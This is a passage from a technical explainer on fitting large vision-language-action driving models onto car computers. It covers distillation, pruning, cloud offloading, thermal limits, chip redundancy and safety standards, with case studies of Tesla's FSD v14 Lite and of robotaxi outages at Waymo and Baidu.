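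The researchers also tested the model in closed-loop simulation on 100 randomly chosen driving clips. The collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, but the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. With only 100 clips, these differences could easily be due to chance. The test is some evidence that the shortcuts did not make the model much worse, but the released model also drove badly in this simulator, so the test is no evidence that either version is safe.

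### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model that seem to contribute little. Engineers can remove individual parameters, whole layers, or some of the image tokens. Removing scattered parameters often saves little time, because it only sets them to zero, and most chips process parameters in blocks and still fetch and multiply the zeros. Removing nine of a model's 36 similar layers saves about a quarter of the memory and time that all 36 need, on any chip.

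Pruning risks removing a layer that hardly affects the results on ordinary roads but may matter when a traffic light is out. If engineers test mostly on ordinary scenes, that layer will seem safe to remove. Removing image tokens carries a similar risk. When Pei and colleagues cut the tokens from the full set to 432, the number of scenes with a collision nearly tripled, though they had not retrained the model to work with fewer tokens. Engineers normally retrain a pruned model, which recovers some of the lost performance.

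### Distillation

If these methods are not enough, developers can train a smaller model from the start. In distillation, a large teacher model runs in a data centre, without a real-time limit, on recorded or simulated scenes. Developers save its planned paths, and sometimes its written reasoning or the probability it assigns to each option. They then train a small student model, the only one installed in the car, to reproduce these outputs from the sensor data.

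A small student model learns more from a large teacher model than from recordings alone. A recording shows only what the human driver did, while the teacher might assign a 70% probability to slowing down and 30% to changing lanes. The teacher can also label scenes that no human drove, including simulated crashes. Developers can make the student any size, whereas storing a model's weights in four bits instead of 16 shrinks it at most fourfold.

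A student model also copies its teacher's mistakes, and it has too little capacity to learn everything the teacher learned. It is trained to match the teacher on average, so it will tend to lose the teacher's ability to handle situations that were rare in the training scenes. Developers can counter this by including more rare scenes, if they know which ones to include.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are teachers of this kind. Alpamayo 1.5 requires a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and developers use the paths and explanations it generates as training data.

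Waymo uses distillation for its driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains separate teacher models for driving, simulating traffic and judging how well the car drove. The driving teacher is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils it into a smaller student with a similar structure. A separate program in the car checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo also reports that students trained this way improve more as their size increases, but it gives no figures for the size of the driving teacher or its student, or for what the student loses in distillation.

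Chinese carmakers are also developing VLA models. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* mentions that Li Auto has presented one called MindVLA as its next direction, and that Xiaomi's car division introduced Orion. The paper also reports measurements for Orion and a more compact VLA model, MindDrive. Orion's language part has about seven billion parameters, while MindDrive uses two language models with half a billion each. MindDrive needs an estimated 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 45 for Orion, but its average path error is higher, at 0.76 metres compared with 0.68. It is also only 15% faster, taking 443 milliseconds per decision compared with 521.

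### How Tesla made FSD v14 Lite

Tesla used distillation to make FSD v14 Lite for cars that customers already own. Version 14 of the driving software runs on AI4 but not on HW3, so Tesla used the AI4 version as a guide for training a smaller one, according to release notes quoted in *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026). *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the result as the main version with its parameters compressed until HW3 could run it.

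The student model had to adapt to different cameras as well as a slower computer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that the build "distills the driving behavior" of AI4 into both the cameras and the computer of HW3. This is harder than ordinary distillation. If the AI4 version brakes for an object that an HW3 camera shows only as a blur, no student model, however large, can reliably learn when to brake.

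Tesla began releasing v14 Lite to selected drivers in June 2026. HW3 cars had been on version 12.6 since early 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. The new version added parking, reversing and a choice of where to stop on arrival. Schock (2026) reports in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* that version 14.3 Lite had reached older Model S and Model X cars by October, but without those parking functions.

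Elluswamy also said that v14 Lite brought "significantly improved safety", presumably over version 12.6, which it replaced, but he gave no crash figures. That improvement doesn't show that the student drives as safely as its teacher, and v14 Lite still requires a supervising driver.

*Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes a video, posted by an owner in August, of an HW3 car driving over a log at 32 mph on a wet, foggy road without braking. The student model may have lost an ability that its teacher has, the older camera may not have shown the log clearly, or the AI4 version might have hit the log too. Owners' reports can't settle which explanation is right. To find out, Tesla would have to run both versions on the same scene.

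### A slow reasoner beside a fast planner

Developers can also keep a large model and run it less often. In *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model with four billion parameters interprets the scene, and a component with 1.6 billion plans the path. Each decision takes 117 milliseconds if both run every time, but 37 milliseconds, fast enough for 27 decisions a second, if the planner reuses the language model's latest results.

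The 37 milliseconds excludes refreshing those results, which takes the language model another 80 milliseconds each time. If both parts share one processor, each refresh delays the planner or slows it down. The computer also has to hold both parts in memory, which takes about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The planner always receives current images, but its interpretation of the scene may be out of date. When Huang and colleagues gave it an interpretation that was one second old, the average path error rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. The researchers had included similar delays in training, so the planner had learned to allow for them.

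The result is encouraging for ordinary driving, where a one-second-old interpretation of the scene is usually still correct. But suppose a police officer in the road raises a hand to stop traffic. The planner detects the officer at once and can brake if the officer is in the car's path. If the officer is standing to one side, the car has to interpret the gesture, and its latest interpretation may date from before the officer's hand went up. At 30 mph, the car travels 13 metres in one second. A fairer test would use only scenes in which the right action changed during the past second.

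The safest way to divide the work is therefore by urgency. The fast part must handle anything that could require braking within a second, and the slow part can handle the rest. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system divided this way because the company found language models that interpret images too slow for real-time control. A fast component combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar. A slower one might recognise that a vehicle ahead is on fire and suggest another route, even though the lane beside it is clear.

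### Borrowing memory from another processor

A model that is too big for the graphics processor's memory can also use the general-purpose processor and its memory. The hybrid scheme did this for Orion, cutting its estimated peak demand on graphics memory from 45 gigabytes to 29, which let it run in a real vehicle. Orion's language part has 32 layers. The graphics processor runs the first 16 and passes the result to the general-purpose processor, which runs the rest while the graphics processor starts on the next image.

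In a bench test, the scheme shortened the interval between decisions from 520 to 404 milliseconds, but increased the time from image to result from 520 to 760 milliseconds. The paper describes the change as a reduction in latency, yet at 65 mph the car would travel an extra seven metres before reacting to a hazard. In the vehicle, where other driving software was also running, decisions came every 530 milliseconds.

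The vehicle also carried a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory and a powerful server processor, far more than an ordinary car has. The scheme needed about 22 gigabytes of the server processor's own memory, so total memory use stayed about the same. On a chip like Thor, where all the processors share one memory, moving layers between processors would not free any space.

Memory swapping keeps all the calculation on the graphics processor and copies parameters into its memory when they are needed. Roh and colleagues used it to run the 21.5-gigabyte Alpamayo-R1-10B on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. With a standard software library, each decision took 14.5 seconds. They reduced this to 4.1 seconds by copying each layer while the previous one ran and keeping 28 of the language part's 36 layers permanently on the card.

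The planned paths were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. But copying a layer takes 10.9 milliseconds, while using it to generate one token takes 0.9, so the processor is idle most of the time. Swapping layers is far too slow for driving, but it is useful for developers testing a large model on a cheap card.

### Losses that an average can hide

Compression can make a model worse in rare situations while its average error stays the same or falls. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are unusual. Compression reduces the path error by two centimetres in the ordinary scenes and increases it by a metre in the unusual ones. The average error falls by about one centimetre, although the model has become much worse in the scenes where a mistake is most likely to be dangerous.

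Random test scenes may contain no unusual situations. If a situation occurs in one driving clip in a thousand, a random sample of 100 clips, like the one in *FlashDrive*'s simulation, has only about a one in ten chance of including it.

The direct evidence that compression causes such losses comes mainly from robots. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) found that quantization increased both the typical size and the spread of a robot's position errors. A wider spread means more large errors, which are the ones likely to cause a crash in a car. The drift that Chen and colleagues found also suggests such losses, because it appears when a robot leaves familiar situations.

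Summary figures can hide rare failures in driving models, though the studies that show this did not test compression. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) compared two training methods. One had the lower error in the median scene and at the 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of errors exceed, but a few very large errors made its average error 0.35 metres higher. When the researchers counted every error above 20 metres as 20, its average was slightly lower than the other method's.

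A combined driving score can also hide failures. *BLUE* (2026) includes results from Fail2Drive, a closed-loop test with rare events such as animals crossing and completely blocked roads. TCP, a lightweight driving model, scored almost the same in familiar scenarios (24.7) as in rare ones (24.5), but its share of successful drives fell from 39% to 31%.

To find out what compression has cost, a developer can compare the original and compressed models as follows:

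1. Choose categories of rare scenes before compressing the model, and report each one separately. *SteerVLA* (2026) does this for situations such as giving way to an emergency vehicle or getting past the scene of an accident.
2. Run both models on the same scenes with the same random numbers, and count the scenes in which only the compressed model fails. An overall failure rate can stay level while new failures replace old ones.
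3. Use closed-loop simulation, so that small errors can build up. As Waymo points out, traffic in a replayed recording does not react to what the car does.
4. Run the compressed model on the car's own chip, and keep the simulated traffic moving while it decides.
5. List the worst errors individually, along with the average.

Each category needs many test scenes. If compression doubles a model's failure rate from 5% to 10%, a developer would need more than 400 different scenes each for the original and compressed models to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The developer would need somewhat fewer if both models were tested on the same scenes.

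A compressed model may be the better choice for a car even if it fails more often than the original. The delay from an original that takes 717 milliseconds per decision could reduce safety more than compression does. On an HW3 car, v14 Lite should be compared with version 12.6, because the full version 14 can't run there. Outperforming the older software is not enough for unsupervised driving, because no driver is watching to catch the remaining failures.

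## Running part of the model outside the car

A developer can also run part of a large driving model in a data centre, which the car reaches over the mobile network. The processors there don't depend on the car's battery or cooling, and many cars can share them. Parsa and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota and UNIST in South Korea, calculated when this would work in New York City, which has about 2.2 million registered vehicles. Their results come from formulas and published specifications, not tests with cars.

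### Three ways to split the work

The car could send compressed camera, lidar and radar data to the data centre, which would make all the driving decisions. It could instead run the first stage of the model, which turns images into *features* (numbers that describe what is in each part of an image), and send those. Or it could run most of the model and send only *scene queries*, a compact summary that the data centre would use to produce the reasoning and the path.

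The table gives the study's figures for a VLA model that makes ten decisions a second.

| What the car sends | Data sent per second | Processing left in the car | Data centre's work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 100 megabits | 5 TOPS | 60 trillion operations |
| Features | 25 megabits | 550 TOPS | 49 trillion operations |
| Scene queries | 3 megabits | 2,900 TOPS | 2 trillion operations |
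| Nothing | none | 3,000 TOPS | none |

Sending scene queries uses the least data but removes only 3% of the onboard processing. A car with slow memory could benefit by more than 3%, because memory bandwidth usually limits the stages that would move to the data centre.

### Network capacity

Cars near one another share the upload capacity of a cell, the area that one mobile site covers. The study assumes that a 5G cell can receive about 250 megabits a second, which is enough for two cars sending raw sensor data or nine sending features. If a tenth of New York's vehicles drove themselves and 45% of those were on the road at once, the average cell would contain ten of these cars, so 5G would fall just short even if they sent only features.

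5G-Advanced, an upgrade to 5G, would raise the limit to about 27 cars sending features. But Parsa and colleagues note that the busiest cells may have three to five times the average load. That would mean 30 to 50 cars in those cells, so a network with enough capacity for the whole city could still fail at a crowded junction.

Delays also grow before a cell is full, because data from different cars must queue. The study accepts a split only if at most one decision in 100,000 misses its time limit. At ten decisions a second, that still allows one late decision every 2.8 hours of driving. The calculation treats the various network delays as independent, but late decisions would probably come in groups in a crowded cell.

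### The time a VLA model needs

A VLA model in a data centre would miss the 100-millisecond limit even if the network added no delay. For a car that sends features, the study allows 5 milliseconds for the sensors and 5 to 8 for the first stage of the model. The data centre then takes 145 milliseconds on NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 chip, and the car needs another 3 to check the path and issue commands. The total is about 160 milliseconds, of which about 114 are spent reading parameters from memory.

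Parsa and colleagues project that this fixed delay will first drop below 100 milliseconds in 2027, but that will leave almost no time for the network. From about 2028, cars in an average New York cell could use a VLA model by sending features over 6G. With 5G-Advanced, they could do so only in lightly loaded cells, and not before 2029.

These dates depend on networks and chips that don't exist yet. The 6G figures are International Telecommunication Union targets for a standard named IMT-2030, after the year 2030, so a result for 2028 assumes a network that may not be in service by then. The forecast that chip memory bandwidth will grow by about 60% between 2025 and 2027 extends a trend across four NVIDIA chips, but the newest of them has no more memory bandwidth than the one before.

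However, the 114-millisecond estimate may be too high. About 70 milliseconds of it is for producing the path, which the study assumes takes 17 steps that each read 22.9 gigabytes. But Roh and colleagues list only 4.6 gigabytes for the path component of Alpamayo-R1-10B, and *FlashDrive* describes eight steps for its successor. With those figures, the reading would take about 7 milliseconds instead of 70, and the fixed delay would be just under 100 milliseconds. Real software usually runs slower than such minimums, so the true figure is probably in between.

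According to the study, storing the parameters in eight bits instead of 16 would halve the 114 milliseconds. Its result therefore applies to one way of running a VLA model and doesn't rule out data centres in general. But most changes that speed up the model in a data centre would also speed it up in a car, which reduces the need for the data centre.

### A longer limit for slow reasoning

The study also tests a 300-millisecond limit for reasoning that can wait. This setup also pairs a slow reasoner with a fast planner, but the reasoner runs in a data centre. The study assumes that the onboard model still makes a decision every 100 milliseconds and can react to hazards by itself, and that the data centre's answer improves the plan when it arrives.

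For VLA models, Parsa and colleagues checked 432 combinations of network, split, number of self-driving cars and share of them on the road. For 2026, none met the 100-millisecond limit, but 293 met the 300-millisecond limit. A third of the combinations assume that 6G is already available, so 293 out of 432 is not a success rate.

A car can also use the network less by consulting a remote model only when the scene requires it. In *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the onboard software controls the car's immediate actions and decides when to consult a larger vision-language model in a data centre. This version and one that consulted the data centre at regular intervals both completed all 40 test tasks. The risk-adaptive version made 54.1% fewer requests but took longer to complete lane changes. Forty tasks are too few to show whether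 the software would fail to consult the larger model in a rare but dangerous situation.

### When a data centre is cheaper

The financial argument for running part of the model in a data centre is that a private car's computer sits idle while the car is parked, whereas a data-centre processor can serve another car. Parsa and colleagues estimate that onboard hardware for a vision-language-action model costs $8,500 a year. If the car sends features to the data centre, it needs only 550 of the 3,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) on board, which avoids about $6,900 of that annual cost.

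The study's figures also give a rough cost for the data centre. A processor takes 145 milliseconds per decision and a car needs ten decisions a second, so each car on the road occupies 1.45 processors. At $10,000 per processor per year, that comes to $14,500 a year. Dividing the cost among all the cars in the fleet, including parked ones, gives the following amounts.

| Type of fleet | Share on the road at once | Processor cost per car per year |
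|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 5% | $730 |
| Mixed | 45% | $6,500 |
| Robotaxis | 65% | $9,400 |

Running part of the model in a data centre would save the most money for private cars, but for robotaxis it would cost more than using their own hardware. The saving for private cars is smaller than the table shows, because the data centre needs enough processors for rush hour. If 20% of the cars were on the road then, the cost would rise to $2,900 per car. Buildings, network charges and spare processors would add to that cost, although processing requests from several cars together could reduce it.

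The comparison also depends on what the carmaker would otherwise install. The $8,500 is for a computer with a workstation graphics card like the one used in *FlashDrive*, and few carmakers would put such a computer in a private car. The study's figures are $1,000 a year for hardware like NVIDIA's Thor and $400 for its predecessor, Orin. If a developer can distil the model enough to run well on Thor, most of the saving disappears.

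The study's cost comparison for the 300-millisecond tier leaves out the onboard computer that has to drive the car while the data centre is processing. It also leaves out electricity for the data-centre processors, which would add 5 to 12% to the data centre's cost.

### What has to stay in the car

A car can lose its connection, for example when a mobile mast fails, so it needs a complete driving model on board that can at least bring it to a safe stop.

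Parsa and colleagues recommend that regulators require a fallback in every car that relies on a data centre. They would accept either sending only scene queries to the data centre or running a complete, compact end-to-end model in the car. The first option works with a weak signal, but it still needs the data centre to produce the car's path, so only the onboard model covers a total loss of connection.

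The study estimates that such a model needs 85 TOPS, less than 3% of the requirement for a full VLA model. One AI4 chip could probably handle the arithmetic. However, the estimate is based on UniAD, which drove poorly in the simulations by Ji and colleagues. It covers only the processing needed to run a model of that size and does not show whether the model would be safe.

The onboard model must be good enough to handle whatever the car has to do after the connection fails. Pulling over on a road with a wide shoulder is fairly simple, but in a long tunnel without a shoulder, the safest choice may be to drive on to the exit, which requires a model that can handle ordinary traffic. A model that can do more alone needs more onboard hardware, so the carmaker saves less hardware by using a data centre.

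### Advice from a person

Driverless taxi services already use a connection for *remote assistance*, in which a person advises a car that is stopped or uncertain. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. The person might confirm that a junction is clear while the onboard computer keeps steering and braking. An answer can take many seconds, so remote assistance can help with an unusual situation but can't replace the computing needed to avoid a pedestrian.

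Remote help can be delayed when many cars request it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights had lost power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat these junctions as four-way stops, but some cars first requested confirmation from a person. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

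During a power cut, stationary Waymo cars blocked traffic and, in places, one another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which may have made it harder for cars to reach remote staff. Koopman thought the cars' own software had not failed. He blamed Waymo for lacking the capacity to help so many cars at once and for not suspending the service sooner. Waymo said it would improve the software's handling of power cuts.

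Shared data-centre processors could have a similar problem. An operator can plan for the usual number of requests, but a storm or a power cut makes driving harder for every car in the city at once.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Some passengers were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no reported injuries, according to Caixin Global (2026). According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), one passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes, but after ten the passenger pressed the emergency button, and customer service blamed a network fault.

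A lost connection is the most likely explanation, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed it. The police reported only a "system failure", and Baidu had not published a cause by September. An automated message in one car mentioned a network issue, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communication breakdown the more likely cause. So many cars stopping together suggests a fault in something they shared, but that could also have been a cloud service or a software update.

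If the connection failed, the onboard computers stopped the cars but did not move them out of traffic. This doesn't prove that the computers lacked processing capacity, because Baidu may have programmed the cars to stop wherever they were.

China then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It had resumed by July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Some passengers in Wuhan's outer districts could hail Baidu's cars again from August. In November the company was still testing on roads there to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

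In June, China completed the final draft of a mandatory safety standard that covers lost connections. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the draft allows remote assistance but doesn't let the driving system depend on it. If the connection becomes unstable or remote staff can't help, the car must respond safely by itself, for instance by slowing down and pulling over. 王 interprets this to mean that a car that just stops where it is because it can't reach its data centre would not comply. A carmaker would need an onboard system that can find a safe place to stop and drive there without a connection.

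## Allowing for heat, faults and a backup

An onboard computer that has to bring the car to a safe stop without outside help must still work when it is hot, busy with other programs or partly broken. Engineers therefore have to subtract some of the capacity listed on the chip's data sheet to allow for heat and other software, and hold more in reserve in case a chip fails.

### Peak speed and sustained speed

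A chip's headline speed assumes full power and good cooling. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, for example, has a power limit that users can set between 40 and 130 watts, and the headline speed applies at the top of that range. Running at higher power also makes the chip hotter. Under a steady load, it settles at a temperature given by a simple formula:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + (power × thermal resistance)

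Thermal resistance is how many degrees each watt warms the chip above the coolant. Suppose a chip draws 40 watts and has a thermal resistance of one degree per watt. With coolant at 30°C, the chip settles at 70°C. On a hot day, after fast charging has warmed the coolant to 55°C, the chip would reach 95°C. A more computationally demanding driving model that raised the power to 50 watts would add ten degrees.

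Most chips throttle when they get too hot, lowering their clock speed to produce less heat. If an AI4 chip had to slow from 2.2 to 1.5 billion cycles a second, its peak would fall from 122 to 83 trillion operations a second. A calculation that took 80 milliseconds when the chip was cool would take 117, which exceeds the 100 milliseconds available to a car that makes ten decisions a second, one at a time. Throttling affects image processing more than text generation, because text generation is limited mostly by memory speed, which may stay the same.

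A short test on a cool workbench won't reveal whether a processor throttles in the heat. In December 2021, Tesla found that a processor throttled during a high-temperature endurance test of the Model 3 and Model Y, according to its *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022). This processor ran the centre screen, not the driving software. In one customer's car, the same kind of overheating had made the screen restart during fast charging. TechPowerUp explained that the cooling system gave the battery priority over the processor.

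Tesla issued a recall about four months after the first test result. Its engineers built units with different suspected faults and heated each one, then used temperature readings from customers' cars to estimate how many were affected. By May 2022, Tesla had 59 related warranty claims and knew of no crashes. The recall covered almost 130,000 cars, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla has to patch 130K cars because their Ryzen APUs are overheating*, and Tesla fixed the problem with a software update.

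### Power from the battery

The computer's power use also shortens the car's range. Patel and Kostovic noted that the label on AI4's housing allows for 16 volts at 10 amps, or 160 watts. This is an upper limit, so AI4's average consumption is probably lower. They also found that AI4 draws about twice as much power as HW3 when idle.

If an electric car uses an average of 5 kilowatts in town and 18 on the motorway, adding a 160-watt computer would cut its range by 3% in town and 1% on the motorway. The loss is larger in town because the car takes longer to cover each mile. The workstation graphics card in the *FlashDrive* experiments, which NVIDIA rates at up to 600 watts, would cut the range by 11% in town and 3% on the motorway, before counting the extra cooling.

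Tesla engineers are considering simpler, lower-power versions of the AI5 and AI6 chips for future cars because the existing designs draw enough power to reduce driving range. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, which summarises The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*.

### What other software uses

The operating system, the camera software and the programs that record data or check for faults also use memory and bandwidth, which leaves less for the driving model. If they use a fifth of an AI4 chip's bandwidth, the minimum time per token for the four-bit example model with ten billion parameters rises from 22 to 28 milliseconds. The divided Orion model took about 30% longer between decisions in a vehicle running other driving software than on the bench.

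Other programs may also be busiest just when the model has to run quickly. For instance, a car that saves video after a near miss writes a lot of data just when it may need to react again. Engineers therefore have to measure how long the model takes to run while the other programs are busiest.

The next table applies these deductions to one AI4 chip. The second row uses 40% of peak speed, as in earlier calculations, and the two 20% losses are illustrative. Engineers would measure all three percentages for a real car.

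| Allowance | Trillion operations a second left |
|---|---|
| Peak speed | 122 |
| The model keeps 40% of the arithmetic units busy | 49 |
| Heat slows the chip by 20% | 39 |
| Other software takes 20% of the remainder | 31 |

The driving model can rely on about a quarter of the chip's peak speed. At ten decisions a second and 3,000 tokens per decision, that is enough for a model with about 520 million parameters, compared with 800 million before allowing for heat and other software. Adding the peak speeds of both AI4 chips gives 244 trillion operations per second, eight times what one chip can deliver to the driving model when it is hot and running other software.

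### Two chips as a backup, or as one larger computer

A carmaker that installs two chips can have both run the same complete model and compare the results. A difference reveals a hardware fault, such as a corrupted number in memory. It doesn't show which chip is wrong, so each chip also needs ways to test itself. Comparing results also won't reveal an error in the model. If the model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, both copies will make the same mistake.

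A cheaper option is to run the full model on one chip and, on the other, a smaller model that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. The carmaker can also split one large model across both chips, but the car then needs both chips working to drive normally.

Suppose a model split across two chips needs 70% of their combined capacity. If each chip has 100 units, the model needs 140. When one chip fails, the other can supply only 71% of that. If processing were the only limit, the car could keep driving, making about seven decisions a second instead of ten.

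If one chip fails on a computer with 8 gigabytes per chip, like HW3, the remaining chip can't run the whole model, which would take up 11.2 gigabytes. The half stored on the failed chip would also be lost. The car could load a smaller model from storage, but reading 5 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes 2.5 seconds. At 65 mph, the car would travel 73 metres in that time without a working driving model.

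The backup model must therefore already be in memory on both chips, because either could fail. With the main model spread evenly, each chip has 5.6 gigabytes in use and 2.4 left for the backup, the operating system and everything else. The backup can be at most about a fifth the size of the main model. Memory limits its size because, once the main model has stopped, the backup can use all of the surviving chip's processing speed.

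A car that must drive equally well after losing one of its two chips can't use a main model that needs more than 50% of their combined capacity. In a supervised car, 70% might be acceptable because the driver can take over. In an unsupervised car, 70% is safe only if the small backup model can handle every situation in which a chip might fail, including driving in the middle lane of a busy motorway.

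Two chips also give less protection if they share a board, a power supply or a cooling system. Suppose each chip fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car needs ten seconds to stop after the first failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both chips before the car stops is about one in two trillion per hour of driving. If one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause that disables both chips, such as a coolant leak, the chance rises to about one in ten million per hour.

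### How Tesla has used HW3's two chips

Tesla presented HW3 in April 2019 as a computer that could keep working if one of its two chips failed. Pete Bannon, who led the chip's design, said each chip had its own memory and ran its own operating system. Half the cameras drew power from one supply and half from another, but both chips received all the images. Each chip produced its own plan for the car, and the two chips compared plans before the car acted. Musk said the car would keep driving if a chip failed, and that the computer was far less likely to fail than a human driver was to lose consciousness. Bannon and Musk were describing the design and gave no failure rates from the road.

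Since about 2020, owners who examine their Teslas' software have reported that Tesla had moved some of the driving networks to HW3's second chip because the first had run out of capacity. Tesla has not confirmed this. If the reports are correct, HW3 no longer ran two full copies of the driving software, but they don't show whether either chip could still bring the car to a stop on its own.

Tesla also hasn't published how v14 Lite is divided between the chips. Splitting the work across both chips would be reasonable for supervised driving, because the extra capacity could improve everyday driving and chips rarely fail. But good supervised driving on HW3 would then not be evidence that the same computer could drive unsupervised, because an unsupervised car would need some of that capacity for its backup.

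### Backup computers in driverless cars

Waymo's cars carry a second computer that runs all the time and is designed to stop the car safely if it detects that the main one has failed. The company also describes a separate collision-avoidance system, along with backup steering, brakes and power supplies. These systems matter as much as the second computer, which can't stop the car if the electrical fault that disabled the main computer also disabled the brakes.

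Baidu introduced its RT6 robotaxi in 2022 with two computing units totaling 1,200 TOPS, but that figure doesn't show how much of the driving software one unit could run alone. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs a collision-avoidance system alongside its main driving software. This system uses different methods to detect obstacles, so it may catch a mistake that two copies of the same model would both make.

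Tesla has given no comparable account of what AI4 does in its robotaxis when a chip fails. Patel and Kostovic report that AI4 has 12 camera connections, one of them reserved as a backup. But a spare chip and camera connection don't show that the software can drive with one chip missing.

None of these descriptions gives the backup's speed, the size of its model or how often it has had to take over, so readers can compare the companies on whether they describe a separate backup, but not on how well it drives.

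### HW3 overheating after v14 Lite

Tesla released v14 Lite to HW3 cars generally on 21 July 2026. Within two weeks, owners were reporting overheated and failed computers.

The car records a fault when the computer's circuit board gets hotter than 90°C, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). Several owners posted screenshots of this fault from the car's service menu, and more than one logged 96°C. Stumpf reports in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers* that others claimed temperatures of up to 102°C.

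When the fault occurs, the car shows a red warning, hands control back to the driver and keeps FSD off until the computer has cooled. Some owners said that their computers had failed completely and that Tesla's service staff had told them they needed new ones. A replacement outside warranty costs about $2,900 to $3,500, according to *Tesla’s FSD Lite pushes aging Hardware3 to the boiling point* (McDee, 2026).

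The screenshots are good evidence that some computers overheated, but not that v14 Lite was the cause. The same fault had appeared on HW3 cars for years, and Electrek reports that it usually comes from a cooling system problem such as low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. Tesla also released the software in midsummer, to cars two to seven years old. According to McDee, HW3's cooling loop also serves the battery and the cabin, so heat from either can reach the computer.

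The number of affected cars is also unknown. Tesla sold between three and four million cars with HW3, and four owners had contacted Electrek directly. Stumpf calls the reports anecdotes and notes that many other owners said their cars were working normally. Owners who had read about the problem would also have been more likely to open the service menu and find a fault that was already there.

A link is still plausible because a model that keeps more of the chip busy draws more power, and a few extra degrees could push a car with weak cooling past 90°C. But a larger model doesn't always produce more heat. If HW3's processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, its arithmetic units may sit idle longer than they did with the older software.

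Earlier cases show how hard it is to identify the cause from repairs. Washington describes a 2023 Model 3 whose driving computer overheated for months, before v14 Lite existed. Tesla replaced the computer three times, along with the radiator, pumps and coolant lines, and then told the owner the software was to blame. Notebookcheck's *Tesla HW4 computers are failing just as FSD 13 is rolling out* describes premature failures of the newer AI4 computer.

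Tesla did not respond to Stumpf's request for comment, and had not confirmed by the time Electrek published its report that the software was damaging computers. Later in August, Lambert wrote that Tesla had released v14.1 Lite partly to address the overheating, but he cited no statement from the company. None of these reports mentions a recall or a regulatory investigation. The OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* presents the software as the cause, but it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, based on the same news coverage, and does not represent the organisation's official view.

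Tesla could probably answer the question with fleet data, as it did for the screen processor in 2022. It would need to compare the same cars before and after the update, in similar weather and with similar driving, and count how many exceeded 90°C or needed a new computer.

A computer that hands over control at 90°C is suitable only for supervised driving, because an unsupervised car can't hand control to a passenger. It has to start looking for a place to stop while the computer still works. If the temperature is rising by two degrees a minute, a car that starts looking at 84°C has three minutes to get off a motorway before the computer reaches 90°C. A second chip on the same board may not help, because heat can affect both chips at once.

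### What standards and rules require

The main safety standards and rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that the car can handle faults and stop safely. None of them sets a minimum number of TOPS, gigabytes or parameters, so manufacturers have to work out how much computing that takes.

| Standard or rule | What it covers | What it requires of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Detect dangerous faults and respond in time |
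| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken | Show that the system performs well enough for its intended use |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety of the whole autonomous vehicle | Support a reasoned safety case with evidence |
| UN Regulation 157 (in force since 2021) | Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads | Detect failures, avoid specified collisions and stop if the driver does not respond |

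ISO 26262 is the most specific about computing. It grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. For the highest grade, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours. The pair of chips with a shared cooling fault, which failed together once in 10 million hours, would exceed that limit tenfold.

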